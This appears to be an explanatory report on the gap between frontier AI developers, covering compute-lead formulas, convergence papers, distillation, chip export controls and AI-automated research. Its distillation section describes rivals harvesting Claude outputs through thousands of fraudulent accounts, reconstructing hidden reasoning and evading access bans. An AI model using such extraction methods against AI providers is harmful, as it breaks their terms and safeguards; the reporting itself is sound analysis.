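The estimates so far assume that k, the ratio of the leader's compute to its rival's, is constant, which keeps the lead constant too. If k instead doubles every year, ln k rises by 0.69 a year, and with G = 15 the lead grows by 3.1 months a year. A leader that starts with twice its rival's compute is about 3 months ahead at first, 6 months ahead after one year and 9 after two. If algorithmic progress is sixfold a year, the lead grows by 2.4 months a year.

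These figures assume that the rival's training compute stays on the fivefold trend while the leader's grows tenfold. The ratio between them also doubles if the leader stays on the trend and the rival's compute grows only 2.5-fold. In that case the rival's G is 7.5, and each doubling of the ratio puts the rival another 4.1 months behind. The formula uses the rival's growth rate, which is easy to forget when the published trend describes the leaders.

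Among the top companies, the compute ratio does not seem to be doubling. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported on 18 November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If a dollar buys the same amount of compute at both companies, the ratio of Anthropic's compute to OpenAI's grows by a third each year. At G = 15, that is worth 1.3 months a year.

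The current ratio is less clear. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents (units of the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip) at the end of 2025. Anthropic probably had more than 1 million. If so, OpenAI had fewer than 3 million, which is less than three times Anthropic's total and an advantage worth under 4.9 months. But as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains, such figures combine the computing power used for research, training and serving customers. A company with half the chips can therefore train an equally large model if it devotes twice the share of them to training.

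Comparisons with China offer larger compute ratios and a rough test of the formula. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. With equal algorithms and G = 15, that ratio should give a lead of more than ten months. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Under the same assumptions, a seven-month lag corresponds to a ratio of only about five.

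Several explanations could reconcile the numbers. Anthropic may use much of its compute to serve customers, which would make the ratio in training compute smaller, and the best Chinese model often comes from a company other than these two. Chinese developers may also narrow the gap by copying methods or outputs. Or algorithmic progress may be faster than threefold a year. A ratio of ten is worth seven months if G is about 52, which requires algorithms to improve slightly more than tenfold a year, close to Ho's best guess. We cannot tell from the observed lag alone which explanation is right, so the match does not confirm his number.

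### A rival whose budget never grows

The formula compares developers who both keep spending more. Gundlach and colleagues ask what happens to one who does not, and they measure the gap in loss. They start from a scaling law in which a model trained with C FLOP has this loss:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Training can never remove the final 1.7. Both developers begin with $1,000, which buys about 10^20 FLOP and leaves 0.85 of removable loss. With the paper's growth rates for chips, algorithms and spending, given earlier, effective compute grows each year by a factor of a = 3.9 for the developer with the fixed budget and b = 14 for the leader. After t years the gap in loss is

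gap = 0.85 × (a^(−0.155t) − b^(−0.155t))

The gap is zero at the start and returns to zero in the end, because both terms shrink towards nothing. It is widest at the point where both developers are improving equally fast:

years to the peak = ln(ln b / ln a) / (α × (ln b − ln a))

Here α is the exponent of the scaling law. With α = 0.155, the Chinchilla exponent from a 2022 study, the peak arrives after 3.3 years. With the older exponent of 0.057, the formula gives 9.1 years, which the paper rounds to about ten. The size of the budget affects only the date from which these years are counted, which is 2017 for $1,000 and 2019 for the $25,000 to $50,000 that GPT-2 cost.

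The table uses the loss formula with the exponent of 0.155. The last column, which the paper does not report, converts the gap into a lead.

| Years since the start | Removable loss, fixed budget | Removable loss, leader | Gap in loss | Lead in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.9 |
| 3.3 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 9.3 |
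| 20 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 18.6 |

Under the same assumptions, the gap in loss closes while the lead in time grows by about 11 months every year. After 20 years the two models predict text almost equally well, but the developer with the fixed budget will need almost another 19 years to match the model the leader already has. The claim in the paper's title, that "meek models" will inherit the earth, is true only of the loss column.

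The remaining difference in loss may also be too large to ignore. The paper includes a formula for how many tokens of text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts human writing better, with a 5 per cent chance of error. For the gaps above, the formula gives about 13 tokens at the peak and 30 after ten years. A human reader would need much more text, but if an ideal observer can tell two models apart within a couple of sentences, the models have not really converged.

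Gundlach and colleagues looked for the predicted pattern in benchmark results but describe their data as inconclusive. They first compared the best model overall with the best one that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to run, and found that the gap was narrowing rapidly. However, that comparison concerns the cost of using a model, which falls much faster than the cost of training one. To test their theory about training, they needed data on training compute, which they lacked, so they used the number of parameters instead. On that measure, the gap seemed constant or widening. Under their theory, the gap for models with 7 billion parameters should peak around 2027, but the largest gap they observed on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, came in 2023 and 2024.

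Parameter counts are a poor substitute, as the paper acknowledges. Companies publish them only for open models, and a developer can make a small model unusually strong by training it for longer or on a larger model's outputs. The theory has therefore not had a fair test.

### Which gaps close and which widen

Fogelson and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the earlier paper, set out to find which measures of performance behave like loss. They again compare two developers who start level, one whose effective compute grows as a^t and one whose grows faster, as b^t. A measure converges if the difference between their scores eventually goes to zero, whatever the growth rates.

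If a measure has an upper limit and more compute never lowers the score, the gap between two developers' scores must eventually vanish, because both rise towards that limit. This applies to every test scored from 0 to 100 per cent.

The paper compares the growth of a measure that has no ceiling to that of log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The logarithms of a^t and b^t are t × ln a and t × ln b. The difference between them keeps growing, but their ratio stays fixed at ln b / ln a. Taking the logarithm again turns this fixed ratio into a fixed difference, so two scores that rose exactly as log log C would settle into a constant gap. If a measure grows steadily enough for the theorem to apply, the two scores converge only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C.

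Very few useful measures grow as slowly as log log C, which rises only from 3.8 to 4.2 when compute increases ten-billion-fold, from 10^20 to 10^30 FLOP. General capability scores grow much faster, roughly in proportion to log C. On such a score, the gap between these two developers would widen by the same number of points every year. If a score rises as a power of compute, the gap would widen exponentially.

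The paper's best illustration takes one trend and reads it in two ways. It starts with METR's time horizon, which measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes, and assumes that the frontier doubles every seven months. From the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, a developer with a fixed budget follows the same path at 55 per cent of the speed. The researchers then use METR's relationship between task length and success to find how often each developer's model completes a task of a given length. Running their published code with its original constants gives these values:

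| March of | Horizon, leader | Horizon, fixed budget | Success on 1-hour tasks, leader | Success on 1-hour tasks, fixed budget | Gap in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.1 hours | 0.4 hours | 51% | 29% | 22 points |
| 2027 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 89% | 56% | 33 points |
| 2029 | 123 hours | 4.9 hours | 98% | 80% | 19 points |
| 2031 | 1,325 hours | 18 hours | 99.8% | 92% | 7 points |
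| 2033 | 14,263 hours | 67 hours | 99.97% | 97% | 3 points |

The gap in success on one-hour tasks peaks at 34 points in the autumn of 2026 and then closes. For four-hour tasks, it peaks at 47 points around the start of 2028. The gap in task length, however, grows without limit. Fogelson and colleagues call these stylised estimates, not forecasts. That caution applies especially to the later rows, since 14,263 hours is about seven years of full-time work and METR has no tasks that long.

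The table quantifies the earlier example of the two software engineers. Reliability works the same way. Models that succeed 99 per cent and 99.9 per cent of the time are less than one percentage point apart, but the first makes ten times as many mistakes. If the user runs a thousand steps in a row without checking them, only the second has a realistic chance of finishing.

Neither reading covers a contest in which the best model wins everything, such as a single government contract awarded on a test score. A tiny advantage is enough to win, so convergence does not help the developer in second place. The paper excludes such cases because its framework uses each developer's score separately. Much of the competition between the leading companies is of this kind, so the gap in revenue can be large even when the measure of capability is bounded.

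### Where the assumptions give way

In their basic form, the months formula and both MIT papers assume that all developers have the same algorithms. Ho calls this clearly false in Epoch AI's newsletter, although he made the same assumption in earlier work. Replacing k with k × m corrects the formula when the leader's algorithms and data are m times as efficient as the rival's. At G = 15, a leader with twice the compute and algorithms three times as efficient is 7.9 months ahead. A rival with half the leader's compute but algorithms twice as efficient is level with the leader.

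Nobody outside the companies knows m, and it can be large. Ho mentions that OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and that the two performed similarly although GPT-5 had used about a fifth of the training compute. By the uncorrected formula, xAI's fivefold advantage should have been worth seven months. It was worth about one month, or less if OpenAI had finished GPT-5 some time before releasing it. When two companies' compute differs by a factor of two or three, differences in method can easily outweigh the difference in compute.

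Differences between companies' algorithms also distort the estimate of G. Parker Whitfill, an economist who has studied the same data, argued that ignoring these differences could make progress look much faster or slower than it is, and that the true rate might be as low as one-ninth of one of Ho's estimates. The long-run results of Fogelson and colleagues are less sensitive to these differences. If leaders keep some discoveries secret, the trailing developer progresses more slowly and convergence takes longer, but bounded measures still converge as long as some progress reaches everyone.

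A subtler problem is that an algorithm can help large training runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by many of the same MIT researchers, tested this with small models. In one comparison described by Epoch AI, replacing an older design called the LSTM with a modern Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extrapolated to the size of real frontier models, the total efficiency gain in the study is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. Changes whose benefit grows with scale account for a factor of 1,309 of that gain, and all the others together account for a factor of only 2.6.

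This makes a compute advantage worth more, because a rival gets such gains only by training larger models itself. In the extreme case, all measured algorithmic progress is a by-product of scale, and how fast the rival catches up depends only on the growth of its training compute. G in the formula is then 5 instead of 15, so twice the compute is worth 5.2 months and ten times the compute is worth 17.2 months.

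The truth is probably well short of that extreme. When someone invents a design that scales better, every developer who adopts it gains at once, so some progress comes with time. The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and applying their results to frontier models requires extrapolating across another five orders of magnitude. They also left out post-training and did not test improvements in data. Ho, writing in early 2026, points out that capabilities had risen over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which suggests that better data caused much of the improvement. The seven-month Chinese lag is also hard to reconcile with a 17-month lead for every tenfold advantage in compute, unless other forms of catching up are very strong.

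The loss model also assumes that all developers train on the same fixed body of human text, so they all approach the same limit and a larger budget only gets a developer there sooner. Reinforcement learning and artificial data remove this shared limit, because developers can choose new tasks and train models to do things that no human text demonstrates. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their model holds in these cases. This kind of training has become central to frontier models since 2024, so that uncertainty now applies to much of what the leading companies do.

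A small difference in loss can also correspond to a large difference in ability. For instance, a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict arithmetic well, but so little text involves arithmetic that learning them lowers the average loss only slightly. In OpenAI's published figures, GPT-4 and a model that began to solve open mathematical problems differ in loss by only about 0.15, which is less than the peak gap of 0.20 in the table above. OpenAI's figures come from a different body of text, so the two gaps are not directly comparable.

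The time horizon is the assumption that matters most for a forecast covering the next two years. Convergence is a long-run prediction, and a gap that starts at zero must widen before it can narrow. Suppose a developer that is level with the leader today freezes its budget. At the rates Gundlach and colleagues use, the gap in loss widens for more than two years. After two years, the leader has about 13 times as much compute as the other developer and a lead of 22 months. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead, the gap in loss peaks after about two years, so it still doesn't narrow within the forecast period.

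OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not freezing their budgets, so a constant compute ratio is a better starting point for them. If the leader keeps ten times a rival's compute for two years with G = 15, the gap in loss shrinks by 57 per cent, but the gap on an index that is linear in log compute stays the same, and so does the lead of 10.2 months. A forecast of "convergence" over that period could therefore be right or wrong depending on which of these three measures is used to score it.

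## How rivals catch up

With equal algorithms and typical growth rates, a tenfold compute advantage gives a developer a lead of about ten months. A trailing developer can often catch up sooner because it is aiming for a level that someone else has already reached. It can buy the same computing power later at a lower price, copy the leader's methods, hire the leader's staff or train on the leader's outputs.

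### Chips, methods and people

Cheaper chips help the least, because the leader can buy them too. At recent rates of improvement, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would have to wait six or seven years to afford the compute the leader uses today.

Rivals can catch up by adopting the leaders' methods. Epoch AI notes that Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, and that developers with less compute can adopt such innovations without paying for the research. Suppose a leader tries ten ideas at $100 million each and only one works. A rival that learns which one worked can reproduce the result for $100 million, a tenth of what the leader spent.

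Rivals learn from a new model that a result is possible, even if the leader publishes nothing. They can then invest in an approach that had looked too risky. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek seemed to catch up within months of OpenAI introducing o1, while using less training compute. It is hard to say how much knowing the result was possible contributed. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US congressional committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and harvested its models' outputs.

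Staff who change employers take with them unpublished methods and knowledge of what failed. This is hard to measure because companies don't disclose what new employees bring. Rivals can also catch up through theft. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* cites a Google report that hackers have targeted AI companies' models and source code. A rival that stole a model's weights would close the gap immediately, while one that stole only the code would still have to pay for training.

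### Distillation

In the original technical sense, distillation trains a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to each possible next token. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that people now use the word more loosely for training a weaker model on answers collected from a stronger one. The difference matters because a developer can see all the probabilities from its own models and from open-weight ones, while a customer of a closed model usually sees little more than the text.

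Distillation can save a lot of compute. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3 per cent of the compute. If a rival could match a frontier model with 3 per cent of its compute, that would offset about 15 months of lead at G = 15. But BERT was tiny by today's standards, DistilBERT's developers had full access to it, and the missing 3 per cent of capabilities might take the most compute to match.

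Distillation can also replace some reinforcement learning. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) cites one developer's report that distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning with about a tenth of the GPU hours. A teacher model can give feedback on every token, so a 2,000-token answer can receive 2,000 pieces of feedback, while reinforcement learning typically gives one reward for the whole attempt.

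Rivals who can see only a closed model's text output can still use the model to write worked solutions, invent training tasks or grade their own models' answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using its Claude models in such ways through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

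The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a developer gained. MiniMax had almost four times as many as Moonshot, but MiniMax made none of the Chinese models that first matched the American record-holders on the ECI.

The NSA, CISA and FBI make a stronger claim in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They call distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and say it significantly shortens development, but they don't say by how much. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. Some details in the advisory are doubtful. It says DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but it includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among them, which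 came out in August and September 2025.

The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, less than seven weeks before Kimi K3's release on 16 July. That is enough time to improve a model's post-training but probably not to affect most of its pretraining. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's performance to its own changes to the model's architecture, according to TechCentral's *Beijing warns of retaliation over US threats to Chinese AI firms*.

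Distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller model but cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which is based on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. A White House memorandum from April 2026 made a similar point. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer always true and gives GLM-5.1's cybersecurity skills as a counterexample.

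American developers learn from Chinese models too. Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. This was legal because Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid similar use of their models' outputs.

### The falling cost of matching an existing model

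Catch-up algorithmic progress is the factor by which the training compute needed to reach an existing capability level falls each year. It includes the effects of better methods, better data and distillation. The best-known estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the rate at 16- to 60-fold a year for models released from 2023 to 2025.

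The method starts with a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and finds the first model known to have reached it. It then picks out each later model that reached the score with less training compute than any before it, and fits a line through these models. The slope of the line gives the annual fall in the training compute needed to reach that score. Across scores from 5 to 60, the median fall is 16-fold per year. A weighted average, with weights that MIRI chose by judgement, is 57-fold.

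*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. Its detailed results range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold per year. The median is safer to use than the weighted average, which drops to 25-fold when the one extreme value is removed. MIRI's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200. A commenter who considered the method unreliable still predicted a similar rate, a fall of about 13-fold over the following year.

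These rates exceed the usual threefold estimate of general algorithmic progress partly because that estimate covers only pretraining, while MIRI's rates include post-training and distillation. General progress also refers to gains from better methods at the frontier, where developers have no stronger model to learn from.

Part of the difference comes from measuring against models that used compute inefficiently. In Epoch AI's May table, Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 with 86 times less compute, six and a half months later. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given score would fall more than 3,000-fold a year. But GPT-5 had already outscored Grok 4 with far less compute, so most of the 3,000-fold rate reflects how much compute xAI used for Grok 4. Later models may also score higher because their developers tuned them to the benchmarks, and reasoning models get part of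 their performance from inference compute, which the method leaves out.

MIRI also compared two Alibaba models as a check. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed to match a given model falls about 40-fold a year. Because Alibaba made both models, some of what looks like catching up is ordinary progress within one developer.

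The rate determines how much compute a follower saves by waiting. The table shows the share of the leader's training compute the follower would need to match the leader's model after each delay. Four months is roughly the average lag of open-weight models, and seven months is roughly that of Chinese models.

| Catch-up rate per year | After 4 months | After 7 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
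| 3-fold | 69% | 53% | 33% |
| 16-fold | 40% | 20% | 6% |
| 20-fold | 37% | 17% | 5% |
| 60-fold | 26% | 9% | 2% |

If the leader spent $1 billion on compute for its model, a follower could match it a year later for $50 million if the compute needed falls 20-fold in that time, or for about $34 million if chips also get cheaper. Across MIRI's interval of 2-fold to 200-fold, the $50 million figure would range from $5 million to $500 million. None of these figures includes the costs of staff, failed experiments or access to a teacher model.

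The months formula calculates how long a rival needs to reach an existing level, so the catch-up rate is arguably the right rate to use. With fivefold growth in compute and 20-fold catch-up progress, G is 100, and a tenfold compute advantage gives a lead of 6.0 months instead of 10.2. MIRI's interval gives a range of 4 to 12 months, so the observed Chinese lag falls within the range but does little to narrow the estimate.

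### Competition on leaderboards

How fast a follower catches up also depends on where it invests. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model this as a contest. Each developer divides its investment among capabilities such as mathematics and coding, and a production function turns the investment into scores. Some developers' production functions are better than others'. The payoff for developer i is its average chance of beating a rival j, minus the cost of its investment:

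payoff = average over rivals of [sum over capabilities of w × σ(θ_i − θ_j)] − cost

Here θ is a developer's score on a capability, w is that capability's weight, and σ converts a difference in scores into a chance of winning, as Arena's formula does.

The paper proves that if returns to investment diminish fast enough, there is an equilibrium, meaning a set of investments where no developer can do better by changing only its own. Without diminishing returns, and with an evaluator who rewards tiny leads heavily, the trailing developer always prefers to leapfrog the leader, so no equilibrium is reached. Developers with different strengths may also specialise. In one example with two developers and two fields, each developer is four times as productive as the other in one field and invests only in that field.

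Raman and colleagues then repeat the contest so that investments accumulate, and prove that all gaps shrink to zero under two conditions. The extra capability from each further unit of investment must fall towards zero, and developers must improve enough where they trail:

sum of (gap × improvement) ≥ β × sum of (gap²)

Each gap is the distance to the best score on one capability, and β is a positive constant. With one follower and one capability, the second condition means the follower gains at least β times its gap in every round. Suppose β is 0.2 and the follower starts 100 points behind. It gains the minimum, 20 points, in the first round while the leader gains 10, so the gap falls to 90. If the leader keeps gaining 10 points a round, the gap settles at 50, because the follower then also gains 10. The gap disappears only if the leader's gains fall to zero, which is why the first condition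 is necessary.

The paper also derives a case in which the second condition holds, with

β = pμ / (M + pμ)

Here μ measures how much a trailing developer can still improve relative to its gap, p how much improvement raises its chance of winning, and M how steeply the cost of extra investment rises. If pμ equals M, the trailing developer gains at least half its gap in each round. If M is three times pμ, it gains at least a quarter. This assumes that every kind of investment improves every capability in which the developer trails, which is often unrealistic.

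The condition on the leader's gains is harder to apply to today's frontier. In the model, no developer spends more than winning is worth, so spending per round has a ceiling. But real training budgets keep growing, and the frontier on the ECI is still rising. The gap could therefore stay constant even if rivals have strong incentives to catch up.

The researchers used Arena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026, covering 422 models from 59 organisations. For 12 developers with enough new flagship models, they compared how much each new flagship improved on its predecessor with the predecessor's gap to the best rival, in eight categories such as coding and creative writing. When that gap was 10 points larger, the new model improved by 4.8 points more on average, with a standard error of about 1.2 points.

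Random error in the old model's rating could create this pattern by itself, because a rating that is too low makes both the model's gap and its successor's improvement look larger. Correcting for this lowered the estimate only slightly, from 0.487 to 0.480 points per point of gap. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers and strongest among weaker models. Because the analysis controls for each developer's usual improvement in each category, it is better evidence that developers fix their weak spots than that trailing companies overtake leaders.

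The field has also become more crowded. From July 2024 to September 2026, the leading model's margin over the 10th-ranked model fell by 53 per cent, over the 20th by 61 per cent and over the 50th by 66 per cent. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold. Users also spread out on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, where the effective number of developers in use grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026.

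None of this measures the gap between first and second place. Suppose the second model was 10 points behind the leader in 2024 and the tenth was 60 points behind, and these gaps are now 20 and 28 points. The tenth-place gap would have fallen by 53 per cent, even though the leader's margin over second place had doubled. Similarly, in Arena's own ratings, the best open-weight model fell further behind the best closed one during much of the same period. Raman and colleagues also caution that their data do not show that competition on leaderboards caused the convergence.

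### What can slow a follower

Secrecy works to some extent, since xAI apparently lacked the methods or data that let OpenAI train GPT-5 with much less compute than xAI used for Grok 4. But outsiders can sometimes reconstruct what a company hides. Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's hidden reasoning.

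Bans on access have been easy to evade. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but resellers offer it there, and one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Restricting the strongest models to verified customers, as Anthropic does with Claude Mythos 5.2, should work better, because rivals need to query a model to distil it. It is hard to tell from published scores whether this has slowed any of them.

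Measures against distillation have become more aggressive. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that officials have advised companies to vary their models' answers and secretly route suspected distillers to weaker models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history, which can be used to extract its models' reasoning.

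The first evidence of a delay came in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report from 26 November. An unnamed person familiar with the matter said that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month, but that better safeguards against distillation had helped to delay it. The company still hoped to release it by the end of the year, so the safeguards could delay it by as little as a month. In the week of the report, Z.ai released the smaller GLM-5.4, which it says matches models about three times its size.

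Chinese developers have stayed about seven months behind the frontier despite export controls on chips, partly because companies can rent chips abroad. A White House official alleged in July that Moonshot had used servers with advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for large amounts of such overseas computing. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. With a year between releases, the frontier would rise by 14 points at the current pace instead of 7, though another Chinese company could release a better model in the meantime.

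The months formula gives a rough comparison of the two policies. The table assumes that the leader has ten times a Chinese rival's compute today and keeps increasing its compute fivefold a year. If copying stops, the rival's catch-up rate falls from 20-fold to threefold. If the chip rules work, the rival's compute grows 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold.

| Scenario | Lead today | Lead after one year |
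|---|---|---|
| Neither policy works | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Copying stops | 10.2 months | 10.2 months |
| Chip rules work | 7.1 months | 9.2 months |
| Both work | 13.7 months | 17.8 months |

The table overstates the effect of stopping distillation, because followers also make progress of their own, so the rate would not fall to threefold. Chip rules have a smaller effect at first, but it grows every year because the compute ratio keeps widening. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. If so, effective chip rules would also limit distillation.

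## Whether automated AI research would let a leader pull away

AI systems that do AI research could widen the gap by speeding up the leader, whereas chip rules and safeguards against distillation widen it by slowing the follower. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion. The argument that this would let one company escape its rivals is that better models speed up the research that produces the next model, and the leader can use its model internally before rivals have anything as good. Its gains would then compound faster than its ideas spread, so its lead would keep growing.

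*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, illustrates the argument with a fictional American company whose rivals start three to nine months behind. AI makes the company's algorithmic research 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and about 50 times as fast by autumn 2027. The starting lead is somewhat long compared with OpenAI's recent leads over the next company, which ran from 1.5 to 4.1 months. But it matters much less than the speed-up, because at 50 times the old pace, two months of research produce as much algorithmic progress as about eight years did before.

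The usual name for the process, recursive self-improvement, causes confusion. METR (2026) notes that some people apply it to any contribution models make to their successors, while others reserve it for growth faster than exponential or for AI development without humans. Under the broad definition, a company can truthfully say that recursive self-improvement has begun even if no company is pulling away from the others.

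### Whether better models speed up research

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to an index published by the company. The index uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5, on which "leads" is level 4, meaning the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI at least does large parts of a task under close direction. None was at level 5, which is full autonomy. Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other work records and used its own models to rate them, so the figures need outside confirmation.

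The index measures who does the work rather than how fast it gets done. If the 26 per cent now took people no time and everything else took as long as before, research would run about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). To double the overall speed, people would also have to do the remaining work about 1.5 times as fast. The index is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card that it has seen no sustained twofold acceleration.

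OpenAI announced in September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. In an investor's blog post, *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, Tunguz (2026) uses OpenAI's data to report that researchers log 3.1 days of agent work for every eight-hour shift. That figure counts all running time, whether or not it produces anything useful.

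Estimates of the speed-up vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times. They also cite Anthropic staff, who reported a gain of about four times with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, starts from a similar eightfold figure and infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. His estimate assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, and others at METR disagree with him. Self-reports are weak evidence of productivity gains. In a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues, AI tools made experienced open-source programmers less productive.

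Automated coding may not let a leader pull away, because writing code is only part of research. Under Amdahl's law, the slowest remaining step limits the gain from speeding up the others. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the whole job becomes only 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double the speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already met this limit, because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. In May 2026, Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration.

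The counterargument is that AI is getting better at the other steps too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can rerun the code behind a published paper and confirm its results. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and were scoring near the maximum fifteen months later. Anthropic has also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its own researchers. Claude models from 2025 beat the researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time. But progress is uneven. Recent models generally outperform people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they fail most complex debugging problems.

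### Whether the leader has the speed-up to itself

A company gains on its rivals only if its research speeds up more than theirs. The leading companies' flagship releases in November 2026 came days apart, so each company's researchers probably have tools of similar quality. A rival that is three months behind has the tools the leader had three months ago.

This objection is weaker if the leader keeps its best model inside the company, as Anthropic has done with Model 2. Rivals cannot buy access to such a model or distil it, and may not know how good it is.

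Companies with equally good models can also get different amounts of work from them, because running models takes computing power. Tunguz estimates that inference for one OpenAI researcher costs up to $2.5 million a year. At that rate, inference for a thousand researchers would cost $2.5 billion a year, which many trailing developers could not afford. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August, or nearly six for each of its roughly 5,300 employees. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading company will reach the hundreds of thousands. If so, the number of agents a company can run may matter more than a small difference in their quality, and the company with the most chips would have the advantage.

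Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the company's S-1, the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the public. In his newsletter, thezvi, he writes that Anthropic says in the filing that it will lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement. This is evidence of what the company intends and fears, but not that anyone will succeed. Anthropic's 2023 pitch deck made a similar claim about 2025 and 2026, yet the leading company changed several times in those two years.

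### The feedback loop as a growth model

Whether the gains compound depends on how much harder research becomes as it advances. Economists describe this with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much training compute to reach the same capability, and let R be research effort. Then

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

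The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort helps. If β is positive, each improvement makes the next one harder to find. With λ = 1 and β = 1, for example, doubling A halves its growth rate unless research effort also doubles. Studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors find that ideas get harder to find, so steady progress has required more and more researchers.

Cunningham and colleagues add AI to this model. Research effort now combines human researchers, the inference compute that runs AI researchers, and the compute for experiments. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which add to research effort, which produces better algorithms. The researchers call the result a self-sustaining acceleration if progress keeps speeding up without any growth in staff or compute. In the simplest version this happens when

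return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

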